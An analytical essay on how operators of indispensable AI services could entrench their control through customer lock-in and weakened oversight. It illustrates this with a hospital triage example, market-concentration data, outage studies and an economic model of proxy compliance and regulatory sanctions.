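# How operators of indispensable AI systems could entrench their control, and what can constrain them

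## What entrenchment means and when an AI operator is indispensable

Hospitals, banks and government offices increasingly rely on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that other organisations run. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which found that about three quarters of financial firms in Britain were using AI by November 2024. When users cannot do without such a system, its operator gains power over them. The operator may use that power to avoid inspection or to make its own position hard to undo, which lawyers and political scientists call entrenchment.

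In a hypothetical small-scale case, a network of twelve hospitals uses one supplier's model to sort emergency patients by urgency. The model works well, and over three years the network lets its paper protocol lapse and moves most of its triage nurses to other wards. Then doctors notice that the model seems to rank older patients with chest pain too low. The network asks for an audit, but the supplier refuses, citing trade secrets, and the contract doesn't require it to agree. The network could cancel, but it would need nine months to buy, test and staff a replacement, and it can't stop triaging patients in the meantime. It drops the request and keeps the system, even though nobody has broken a law.

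The supplier in this case is an operator, meaning a company or public body that runs an AI system, or the computing it needs, and can change or stop it. A health ministry that ran the model itself would also be an operator and could also refuse the audit. The hospitals lack oversight, which is the power of someone outside the operator's leadership to see what it does, question it and compel a change. A hospital that may ask questions but not examine records can't check the answers, and an inspector who can examine everything but has no power to order changes can only report the findings. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) argues that terms of access and programmes for sharing computing power shape who can produce credible knowledge about AI systems.

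### The layers beneath the service

The hospitals probably depend on more companies than the one that signed their contract. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI industry as a network of organisations, in which one is "upstream" of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. The triage application is usually built on a general-purpose model from an upstream developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The model runs in the cloud, on machines that companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out in their data centres. Those machines contain specialised chips designed by firms such as NVIDIA and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, with equipment from the Dutch company ASML.

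One firm often operates at several layers. Google, for example, rents out computing, trains models and sells applications. Model developers can also depend on other firms. According to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), ChatGPT would not exist without Microsoft's early support and infrastructure.

Concentration, meaning how few firms control a layer, is a separate matter. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of the firms' squared market shares, multiplied by 10,000, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among four firms scores 2,500. United States agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The table lists Akimitsu's figures, as of July 2026, alongside what each kind of company could do to a service already running.

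| Layer | Concentration | Hold over a running service |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No figure | Change, restrict or end it |
| Model | Largest provider 19% of usage; index about 1,150 | Alter or retire the model, forbid a use |
| Cloud | Top three companies 63%; index 1,410 | Suspend an account, change terms |
| Chips | One firm about 86% of AI accelerators; TSMC 90% of advanced packaging (index 8,100); ASML all of the most advanced lithography machines (index 10,000) | Limit future supply; ordinarily cannot stop machines already sold |

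There is some reason to doubt the model figure, because it comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models and whose customers made switching easy by choosing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on insuring AI, instead puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) also points out that several competing models may still depend on one cloud company or chip supplier. Customers can therefore have less choice than the number of models suggests.

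### Formal and functional entrenchment

In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, a study of American politics, Levinson and Sachs (2015) define entrenchment, at its most general, as a state in which political change has become harder than it otherwise would or should be. They distinguish two kinds. Formal entrenchment works through the legal rules that govern change, as when a legislature passes a statute with a clause forbidding its repeal, or a party redraws electoral districts so that it cannot lose. Functional entrenchment makes change harder by practical means, without altering those rules.

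The plainest example comes from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. A legislature wants to keep cyclists out of a park permanently but may not pass an unrepealable ban, so it replaces the park's concrete paths with gravel. A later legislature can readmit cyclists, but must first pay for new paths. A more consequential example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress can repeal it by the ordinary procedure, but the programme created a large body of beneficiaries who defend it, as President Roosevelt intended.

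Both forms of entrenchment apply to the hospital. A contract clause barring audits would be formal entrenchment, as would a regulation naming the supplier's product as the only approved one. The missing nurses and the lapsed protocol entrench the supplier in practice, without a formal rule. The distinction matters for policy because, as Levinson and Sachs argue, people who want to entrench themselves can substitute one form for the other. For example, a law against exclusive contracts would not replace the missing nurses.

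In AI, entrenchment means making a position of control harder to remove or correct than it would be under the ordinary rules. For a company, those rules let customers leave, regulators inspect and give orders, owners replace the management, and legislatures change the law. Levinson and Sachs also ask whether an arrangement is now harder to undo than it was to create. The hospital case meets this test if a single purchasing decision installed the system and removing it would take nine months of work.

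Levinson and Sachs doubt that entrenchment can be sharply defined. Nearly every decision narrows later choices, and intent is not a reliable test either, since the American tax deduction for mortgage interest apparently acquired its powerful defenders by accident. Limiting the term to positions of control helps a little, because it excludes things like the QWERTY keyboard, which is hard to displace but which nobody can use to give orders.

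A large market share therefore does not establish entrenchment. Akimitsu, drawing on the economist Carl Shapiro, notes that concentration can reflect efficient firms winning customers. A supplier with 60% of a market may lose it in a year if customers can easily leave, while a hospital network may depend entirely on a supplier with 3%.

Earned success is harder to distinguish from entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs say that a policy which lasts because voters still want it is no more entrenched than the law against murder. The equivalent test for a supplier is whether its customers would choose it again if they still had their old capacities. The condition about capacities departs from Levinson and Sachs, who take people's present preferences as given, however they arose. Under their rule, too many AI suppliers would count as not entrenched. A hospital without triage nurses sincerely prefers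 to keep its triage model, but that preference is little evidence of the model's quality.

Operators can entrench their power without breaking the rules that decide who governs, unlike in an outright seizure of power, such as a coup that uses AI in place of soldiers. Someone who has seized power will usually try to entrench it afterwards, however. Entrenchment also doesn't require a faulty AI system. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power among systemic risks, which can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

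### A test for indispensability

An AI system is indispensable if its loss would do serious harm before its users could replace it. This compares two lengths of time, how long the users can wait and how long a replacement takes. Whether the *operator* is indispensable depends also on how free it is to act. The test has three parts:

1. The users cannot put a working substitute in place in time.
2. Serious harm follows if the service stops.
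3. The operator can decide for itself whether, in what form and on what terms the service continues.

Shelby's method for financial firms comes closest to the first two parts. He rates each AI component by its importance to a service and by how easily the firm could do without it. A component is "substitutable" if another model or provider could take over with acceptable effort, "degradable" if the firm could fall back on staff or simpler software within the disruption it can tolerate, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. His warning about fallbacks applies directly to the hospitals. If a firm has a written manual procedure but no staff who practise it and can still perform it, the fallback is "fictional" and the component is irreducible, however the firm has recorded it. The scheme is qualitative and his cases are stylised, so it can classify dependencies but not measure them.

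Because Shelby is concerned with disruption, he has little reason to ask whether a provider might stop a service on purpose. Marciniak does consider the provider's decisions, and sees the greatest risk to human rights where an important service has a provider that is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque and no effective review is available. It is better to leave opacity and missing review out of the test for indispensability, because they are failures of oversight and whether indispensability causes them is one of the open questions. The test should include the provider's freedom of action. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists availability, prices, permitted uses and model retirement dates as matters a bank leaves to a single model provider. A hospital might need an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published,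 just as badly, but if the hospital ran it on its own machines, no outside company could withdraw it.

What a customer pays for an input is a poor guide to the harm of losing it. Akimitsu makes this point about gallium, a metal that chips need in tiny amounts. If an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium's share is small, so even a steep rise in its price hardly matters, but a chip maker that cannot get any gallium makes no chips. Similarly, if the triage licence takes half a percent of the emergency department's budget, doubling its price adds only another half a percent, while losing the service could close the department.

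**Office software** mostly fails the test. The supplier has wide discretion over a subscription, but users who keep their documents on their own disks can open them in another program, and losing an AI writing assistant for a week is only an annoyance. Mail and staff logins under the same subscription are much harder to do without, because an organisation can stop working within a day of losing them.

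**A cloud region**, a group of data centres that a cloud company runs in one area, comes much closer. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) names a cloud region and a common model interface as things many financial firms could depend on at once, though it reasons from a theoretical model with illustrative numbers. Harm can start within minutes of losing access. Many customers keep copies in a second region, which protects them against a fire or a power cut. But if the same company runs both regions, a bank with no other backup has no substitute if that company decides to stop serving it.

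**A frontier model**, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, may be replaceable for one customer and indispensable for another. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep a backup from a different provider ready to take over. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* describes how a bank could choose a backup by taking the next-best model from another company and recording the gap in Elo points, a rating scale borrowed from chess, as the performance lost by switching. But it adds that any such backup needs its own security, legal and risk review before use. The developer of a travel chatbot can change models in an afternoon, but a hospital that must validate a triage tool on patient data can't switch that quickly unless it did the work beforehand. A claim that an AI company is indispensable therefore means little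 unless the use is specified.

### From dependence to a position that is hard to reverse

Suppose the hospital case went further. The network depends on the model, and switching costs prevent it from credibly threatening to leave, so it gives up a check it would otherwise insist on. The supplier might then hide a fault, raise its price, or persuade the health ministry to write its product into a national standard. If the ministry agrees, the next hospital that wants to leave faces a legal obstacle as well as the practical one, and the dependence deepens. In this causal chain, dependence weakens checks, the supplier uses the resulting power, and its position becomes harder to reverse, which can in turn increase dependence.

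Each link between dependence and entrenchment can fail. A hospital that rehearses its fallback can depend on a model every day and still bargain with the operator. A regulator with its own right to inspect can check the operator even when the hospital has no bargaining power. An unchecked operator may choose not to use its power, out of decency or fear for its reputation. If it does use it, customers may pay for an exit they had been putting off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same standard to far larger claims, arguing that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment and that anyone who predicts it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

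The evidence is uneven along the chain. Cen and colleagues used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships between about 9,700 organisations, but their data omit private deals and don't show how long a customer would need to leave a supplier. Further upstream, there is a documented case of a government exploiting customers' dependence. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, began requiring export licences for the metal in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu reports that the price outside China then rose sharply. On the last step, *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) argues that AI becomes infrastructure once others organise their practices around it and cannot replace it without major disruption, and that such dependencies should be assessed before they become difficult to reverse.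 The paper presents this as a conceptual proposition that still needs testing.

Entrenchment is difficult to reverse but not necessarily permanent. Akimitsu finds that the concentration in minerals arises mostly from where they are refined rather than where the deposits are, so other countries could build their own refining capacity. The hospital network could similarly rebuild its ability to triage patients by bringing back nurses and practising the paper protocol while the supplier's system is still running.

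## How customers come to depend on one AI operator

The hospital network came to depend on its supplier without ever deciding to. Each step that made the triage model harder to replace seemed sensible at the time, but together the steps raised the network's switching cost, which is the one-off expense, time and risk of changing suppliers. A customer is locked in when that cost is so high that the supplier no longer believes a threat to leave.

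### What suppliers gain from switching costs

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a study of responsible AI, builds on two older results in economics. Paul Klemperer (1995) argued that switching costs give a firm market power over the customers it has already won, even if it had to compete hard for them. Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro (1988) described a pattern of investing and then harvesting, in which suppliers offer new customers low prices, sometimes below cost, and recover the money from them later.

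Suppose leaving would cost the hospital network $12 million, including new software, clinical tests, retraining and a period of running two systems at once. If the network plans over three years and a rival offers an equally good model, the present supplier can make its terms up to $4 million a year worse than the rival's and still keep the network, because staying would cost no more than leaving. The supplier could raise its price by that amount, or it could cut support or refuse an audit that the network values at the same amount.

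This calculation ignores discounting. If the network discounts future costs at 10% a year, the limit rises to about $4.8 million a year, because it would pay to leave now but suffer the worse terms later. A manager who looks only one year ahead would tolerate terms $12 million worse. If the network spent some money preparing to switch and cut its switching cost to $3 million, the limit would fall to $1 million a year, even if it never left.

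A customer who foresees this can ask for compensation in advance. If several suppliers compete for the contract, each may offer a discount worth up to what it expects to gain later from the customer's dependence, and the customer loses little overall. But buyers often can't predict what they will need in three years. The discount also goes to the hospital, although part of the harm from a refused audit falls on patients whom the model ranks too low.

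In Farrell and Shapiro's model, the firm with locked-in customers typically charges them a high price and leaves new buyers to its rival. New firms can therefore do well even when existing customers are locked in.

### How the cost of leaving builds up

Much of the work of switching operators is rebuilding the connections between a model and the customer's data and software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation histories, links to other applications, and the credentials and access rules attached to them. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), model providers also use their own formats for connecting tools, so a customer who switches has to write adapters. The paper also describes stored memory and hosted databases as costly to export. A shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, reduces some of this work. Rivals also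 copy each other's formats. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a comparison of eleven coding agents (programs that use a model to write and run software), found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted the plugin format of Anthropic's Claude Code.

Most of the expense of moving a long history to a new provider can be temporary. Providers keep a processed copy, or cache, of text that a customer has recently sent, and charge less when the customer sends it again. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of sending the same history to a provider that had cached it and to a new one that had not. The first request to the new provider cost 1,225% more at 10,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and 2,529% more at 200,000 tokens, or about 26 times as much. Without any cache, the new provider was 44–47% cheaper than the old one. The extra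 cost came from losing the old provider's cache discount, and it was temporary because the new provider also cached the history after the first request.

Customers also tune their instructions and tests to one model's habits. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested two coding agents with outdated instructions that contradicted a project's existing code. Codex rewrote working code to match the instructions in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code never rewrote the code this way, and one added sentence stopped Codex from doing so. The experiment did not test switching suppliers, but a company that replaced Claude Code with Codex might find this problem in outdated instructions that had seemed harmless. Most of the effort would go into the testing needed to find it, because the fix takes only a minute.

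Government customers are further restricted to suppliers with the right security approval. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC* reports that Anthropic's government models hold a High certification from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies. Federal staff can therefore use them for sensitive but unclassified work. A rival without the approval can't take over that work, however good its model is. The fewer suppliers hold an approval, the weaker a customer's threat to leave. The Pentagon faced this difficulty when it set out to replace Claude, although it had begun buying from several suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) lists defence contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but a contract does not by itself give a supplier access to every secure network.

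There is less evidence on whether staff lose skills. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) reports an experiment in which 61 students did creative tasks for seven days, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT made students more creative, but the gain disappeared once they no longer had the tool. A week is too short to show whether people forget skills they already had. An organisation can also lose a skill without anybody forgetting it, as the hospital network did when it moved its triage nurses.

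Long cloud contracts add a financial penalty for leaving. A customer may promise to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for a discount. If a hospital group commits $30 million over three years and leaves after spending $10 million, it may still owe the other $20 million, even where portability law bans fees for moving data out. Such a contract ties the customer to the cloud company more than to the model developer. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, offers several models through one cloud (*ContinuityBench*, 2026), so a customer can switch models there and remain just as dependent on Amazon.

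**Cheap introductory offers** are the clearest case of suppliers investing in new customers. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, agreed to offers from three AI companies within fifteen days. According to Costa, the prices per agency were $1 for ChatGPT Enterprise, $1 for Claude for Government and $0.47 for Gemini for Government. Anthropic's offer ran for one year. FedScoop reported that the company's head of sales called the response "overwhelming" and said dozens of agencies were interested.

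An agency that pays $1 still has to connect its records, train its staff and write its procedures around the product. If it wants to leave at the end of the year, it faces the cost of undoing that work, which the original price did not include. This happens even if the companies did not plan to exploit it, and they may have wanted publicity or feedback from a large group of users. Three simultaneous offers also let agencies try several products before settling on one, which should weaken lock-in. The offers fit the investing half of Farrell and Shapiro's pattern. It would be evidence of harvesting if the companies later charged dependent agencies much more to renew than they charged comparable new customers.

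### What happens when a service disappears

Researchers can measure how much people depend on a service when it is suddenly cut off. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban late that month. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) both use public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the change in Italian developers' work with the change in other European countries over the same days. If other influences affected all the countries alike, the difference between the two changes is the effect of the ban.

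ChatGPT outages offer a similar test, because their timing had nothing to do with the stock market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) and *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) examined US share trading during these outages.

| Study | Loss of service | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonabi and colleagues | Four-week Italian ban | France and Portugal; 88,022 developers in all | Productivity down 6.4%; use of new programming languages down 8.4% |
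| Kreitmeir and Raschky | First four working days of the ban | Austria, France and Spain; over 36,000 developers in all | No systematic change in experienced developers' overall output; less experienced ones about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days |
| Cheng and colleagues | Eight outages, February–August 2023 | Average trading volume | Volume down about 10% |
| He | 21 outages, 2023–2024 | Same time of day on the five previous trading days | Small investors' volume down 5.6%, number of trades down 6.3% |

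The two Italian studies disagree partly because they cover different periods. Bonabi and colleagues followed developers for sixteen weeks, and argue that a few days are too short to judge work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, or reach ChatGPT through a private network that hid their location. Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and concluded that they made little difference. An earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), estimated that output fell by about 50% for two business days. The 2024 version, which used a much larger sample, has replaced it, so the 50% figure should no longer count as evidence of dependence.

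The trading studies show that many investors used ChatGPT, but not that they needed it. According to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, trading in the study by Cheng and colleagues fell markedly only after about 30 minutes of an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders. Chong found that the market worked slightly better during outages, with share prices about 9% less volatile and one measure of trading costs down 4.4%. He also warns that some investors may have turned to other AI tools, which would hide part of the effect. Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025) reported that searches for DeepSeek rose by 109% and searches for Claude by 95% during an outage on 10 June 2025, though these figures don't show how many users switched.

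None of these studies tests whether a service was indispensable. Their subjects were mostly programmers and investors who could postpone a task or do it by hand, at a time when few organisations had rebuilt their work around a model. A 6% fall in output in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how losing an AI service would affect a hospital in 2026.

The failure of Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 had wider effects. A fault in the system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases made services in its northern Virginia region unavailable. Many companies' apps and websites, including the AI search engine Perplexity, failed for hours. The incident is evidence that a cloud region can be hard to replace at short notice. But there was no comparison group from which to estimate the harm, and Amazon wanted to restore the service as quickly as it could. If an operator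 interrupts service deliberately, fixing a technical fault may not restore it. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by a director at a technology services company, makes this point about the suspension of Anthropic's Fable model.

Using several suppliers does not always protect a customer either. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all had outages at once, according to OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary. A customer with accounts at all four could have temporarily lost access to all of them.

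### How often customers change suppliers

Businesses rarely replace a model supplier, but they often add another. Costa, a consultant, collected surveys by two investment firms. Menlo Ventures found that only 11% of business teams had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already used. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at very large companies in January 2026, and 81% said their companies were testing or using at least three families of models, up from 68% in mid-2025. Costa warns that Menlo has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI. These investments give more reason to doubt the firms' rankings of the two companies than their counts of how many suppliers a customer uses.

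Satisfied customers also stay, so the 11% figure does not prove lock-in. The 81% figure does not prove that customers can leave, because a company that uses three models for three different jobs may depend on all three operators. Costa argues that companies do treat models as complements, using each for the tasks it does best. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, relied entirely on OpenAI at first. Its own tests then showed that Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis, and it now divides work among three developers. A company that divides work this way has a backup only if it has tested one model on another's job and can move the work in time.

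Some companies have taken steps to avoid depending on one provider. JPMorgan gave more than 200,000 employees a portal that can switch between outside models, so that the bank would not be "beholden to any one model provider", as one executive put it. Smaller customers can buy similar protection. LiteLLM, a program described in *ContinuityBench*, connects an application to more than 100 providers through one interface. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and treats the move as proof that a large enough price difference can overcome switching costs.

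Individuals seem to switch operators most easily. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two chatbots in the previous six months. They recruited mainly through online technology communities, so their sample probably overstates how readily the general public tries new products. Someone who pastes a question into a second chatbot also has far less to move than a company with thousands of connected records.

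### How far competition protects customers

Lock-in is harder to sustain when good substitutes appear quickly. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trail the best models overall by about four months. If a developer withdrew its frontier model or doubled the price, customers could switch to an open-weight model about as capable as the leading model was four months earlier. They would lose little for most office work, which limits what any developer can charge.

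Open-weight models also free customers from a single host, because many companies can run the same model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared such hosts on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Most delivered similar quality, but a few did much worse on one kind of task. When the researchers repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days later, the cheapest adequate host had sometimes changed, for instance because a company had stopped offering the model. Customers therefore have a real choice of host, but they need to recheck that choice over time.

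The leading supplier also changed within two years, so its position is not entrenched in any ordinary sense. Costa reports Menlo figures in which Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that new models on the marketplace OpenRouter gain users quickly and that their usage settles within weeks.

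But changes in market share can make existing customers seem freer to switch than they are. Business spending on generative AI grew from $1.7 billion to $37 billion over the same two years, and Costa notes that every leading provider's revenue rose even as the shares shifted. Anthropic could therefore have gained most of its share from new spending, even if few customers left OpenAI. Farrell and Shapiro's model predicts this pattern, which also fits the survey in which only 11% of teams changed provider.

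Nearly all the evidence of easy switching concerns the model layer, but a customer that changes models may keep the same cloud operator. A four-month lag between models doesn't show how long a bank would need to move its databases, and owning the model's parameters doesn't help a hospital that has no computers able to run them.

The surveys also mostly cover large companies and enthusiasts. Hospitals, courts and benefits offices have to test a new system on their own cases, get it approved and often buy it through public procurement. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared tomorrow, the hospital network would still need most of the nine months to replace its triage model.

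## How dependence weakens customers' and regulators' checks

During those nine months the hospital network can still check the triage system's rankings, but it has less reason to. Checking takes staff time, and the findings help mainly a customer that can use them to win compensation, force a repair or leave. In a mathematical model by Florian Burnat and Brittany Davidson of the University of Bath (*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, July 2026), lock-in leads customers to monitor less, and suppliers respond by doing less to prevent harm. A regulator can make up for this, but only if it is willing to act against a supplier that hospitals can't do without.

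### A model of a supplier and its customer

The model has two players, a supplier and a customer. The regulator makes no choices in it and appears only as fixed numbers for the size of penalties and the strength of independent audits. The order of moves is as follows:

1. The supplier chooses how open its system is to inspection (auditability) and how much work it puts into preventing harm (mitigation).
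2. The customer sees both choices. It buys the system if auditability reaches the minimum in the purchasing rules, and then decides how closely to monitor it.
3. Harm either happens or doesn't. If it does, and there is usable evidence, the regulator imposes the penalty.

For the hospital network, auditability might mean that the supplier hands over a file of test results and known limits before the sale. Mitigation would mean changing the system itself, for example by retraining it to stop ranking older patients with chest pain too low. Monitoring could mean comparing the system's rankings each month with what the patients turned out to have.

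The chance of harm is θ − e, where θ is the risk without mitigation and e is the amount of mitigation. The chance of usable evidence is 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where t is auditability, m is monitoring, and α and β set how much each helps. This chance rises with both, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The costs of auditability, mitigation and monitoring each grow with the square of the amount, so doubling the amount quadruples the cost.

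Lock-in limits what a customer can do with evidence of a failure. A customer that could leave freely would recover a share δ of its loss. With a switching cost of s, which is an index rather than a sum of money, it recovers only δ/(1 + s), which Burnat and Davidson call effective recourse. Suppose a failure costs the network $10 million and δ is 60%. The network recovers $6 million if s is 0, $3 million if s is 1, and $600,000 if s is 9. It stops monitoring when further checks would cost more than the compensation they are likely to bring, so it stops much sooner if it can recover at most $600,000.

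The supplier meets only the minimum for auditability. The customer buys as soon as the supplier reaches that minimum, so more openness wins no extra sale. More openness also costs money and leaves more evidence, which makes a penalty more likely. The customer monitors a little less when the system is more open, but Burnat and Davidson prove that this never cancels out the effect of the extra evidence.

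Mitigation can still benefit the supplier because it lowers the chance of harm and therefore of a penalty. The supplier's best level of mitigation is e = (λF/k)(H + Δ), up to the point where no harm remains. Here λF is the size of the penalty, k is how costly mitigation is, Δ is the strength of independent audits, and H is the pressure from the minimum level of auditability and the customer's own monitoring. When a locked-in customer monitors less, H falls and the supplier mitigates less.

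Burnat and Davidson call this outcome proxy compliance: the supplier fully meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society. If lock-in deepened over the years, patients would come to more harm, but a health ministry that read only the supplier's file wouldn't notice because the file would look the same.

### The worked example

To illustrate the model, Burnat and Davidson set the initial risk at 0.6, the minimum for auditability at 0.2, and the other cost and sensitivity parameters at 1. The best outcome for society is then mitigation of 0.6, which removes the harm entirely.

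| Setting | Switching cost (s) | Independent audit (Δ) | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability alone | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability with independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Portability here means customers can switch suppliers more cheaply. It cuts expected harm by about 27%, and adding an audit cuts it to zero. Monitoring also drops to zero in the last row, because the customer has no harm left to find. The parameters are illustrative and were not estimated from data, so the 27% is not a forecast for any real system.

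In this example, portability isn't necessary if the audit is strong enough. Burnat and Davidson calculate that an audit strength of about 0.42, less than half the strength in the table's last row, removes all the harm however locked in the customer is. Solving their equations for free switching and no audit gives an expected harm of about 0.21, because the customer has to pay to collect the evidence it needs. If s is 9 and the audit strength is only 0.2, the equations give about 0.19. Expected harm is therefore slightly lower with a weak audit and high switching costs than with free switching and no audit.

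Heavier penalties would also work, since by the same equations a penalty about 3.3 times as large removes all the harm without any audit or portability. Burnat and Davidson also consider compulsory incident reports and liability that depends on the harm itself, both of which directly give the supplier more reason to mitigate harm. Reports help only to the extent that they reach the regulator in a form it can act on.

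### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, monitoring helps the customer only by producing evidence for a later claim. A real hospital can also use monitoring to prevent harm. If nurses notice that the system ranks older patients with chest pain too low, they can move those patients up the queue the same day. A hospital network that can't leave its supplier has more reason to watch for such faults, since it will have to live with them for longer. Lock-in could therefore raise monitoring instead of lowering it, and the model's central result would no longer be guaranteed.

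Another odd assumption is that the customer can see how much the supplier mitigates but ignores this when deciding whether to buy. A hospital that could see each supplier's mitigation would prefer the safer system, and suppliers would compete on safety. The assumption is easier to accept as a simplified description of buyers who can't judge mitigation and rely on paperwork instead.

Customers can have recourse even when they can't leave. A hospital, for example, can sue a supplier while it continues to use the product. It may hesitate, because it will need the supplier's help the next time something breaks, but a court that awards damages won't reduce them just because the hospital depends on the supplier.

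Burnat and Davidson acknowledge that their model covers one supplier at one moment and leaves out reputation. The business AI market is growing fast, and many of next year's customers are still free to choose a supplier, so a scandal at one hospital could cost a supplier far more than that hospital's contract. This pressure should weaken as the market matures and most customers have a supplier.

These objections weaken the case for independent audits less than they weaken the claim about monitoring. An audit works in the model because it doesn't depend on whether the customer is willing to look or able to leave, and that would also be true with less restrictive assumptions. But the auditor has to be independent. Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can themselves become proxy compliance, because auditors and suppliers can share an interest in appearing rigorous. An auditor adds almost nothing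 to Δ if the supplier pays them and selects the only records they see.

No one has tested the model directly yet. Burnat and Davidson suggest studying customers before and after a change that makes switching easier. If the model is right, hospitals that gain a real alternative should start to monitor more, and their suppliers should put more work into repairs.

### When a threat to suspend a service is credible

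The regulator in the model always imposes the penalty, but a real regulator has to decide whether to. Its strongest sanction, suspending the service, also hurts the people it is supposed to protect. The threat is credible only if suspension would prevent more harm than the disruption would cause.

Suppose a fault in a hospital triage system will do 50 units of harm if it isn't fixed. The regulator threatens to suspend the system unless the supplier fixes it, but suspension would do 200 units of harm because the hospitals have no other way to sort emergency patients. Carrying out the threat would therefore do 150 units more harm than leaving the fault in place. The supplier can work this out too, so it ignores the threat and doesn't fix the fault.

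Now suppose the network has kept enough trained nurses and a paper protocol that they practise. Suspension would cause only 30 units of disruption, so the regulator would gain 20 by going ahead. The supplier expects this and repairs the fault, so the regulator doesn't have to suspend anything and the nurses may never have to use the protocol. The fallback is therefore worth paying for even if the hospitals never use it.

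The comparison also depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. If the fault does 50 units of harm every year, the total passes 200 after four years, and a single disruption of 200 then does less harm than leaving the fault in place. An official who expects to leave in two years counts only 100 and may let the fault continue. Giving notice can help. If the regulator orders the hospitals to replace the system within nine months, patients suffer the fault for those months, but the hospitals avoid a sudden gap in service.

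A regulator that supervises many suppliers may have reason to suspend one even when the suspension itself does more harm than it prevents. If the suspension causes a net 150 units of harm but persuades ten other suppliers to prevent 20 units each, total harm falls by 50. The regulator would find this hard to defend in public, because the news would cover the disrupted hospitals and nobody could identify the patients who avoided harm at the other suppliers' hands.

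The regulator may also be unsure how large the disruption would be. The supplier often knows best how its system connects to the hospitals' records and equipment, and it gains if the regulator overestimates the damage. Watching the hospitals rehearse their fallback gives the regulator its own evidence of how much disruption to expect.

### Fines and other sanctions that keep the service running

A regulator can largely avoid this problem by fining the supplier instead, and the European Union's AI Act relies heavily on fines. A fine takes money from the company while the hospitals go on triaging patients, so the regulator has little disruption to weigh against it. Customers' dependence alone therefore can't place a solvent company beyond sanction.

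Still, a fine has to be large enough to change what the supplier does. If repairing the triage system would cost $8 million and the fine is $3 million, the supplier saves money by paying the fine. If the regulator catches only one such fault in five, the fine has to exceed $40 million before the repair is cheaper. A fine that large may bankrupt the supplier, which could stop the service, and the regulator would again have to compare 50 with 200.

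Customers might also end up paying part of the fine. A supplier that has kept its price low to attract new customers could raise it, because locked-in customers would find it hard to leave. A supplier already charging the most profitable price would gain nothing by raising it after a one-off fine. A fine also leaves the fault in place until the supplier acts, and a penalty that the courts confirm three years later comes too late to help a patient with chest pain.

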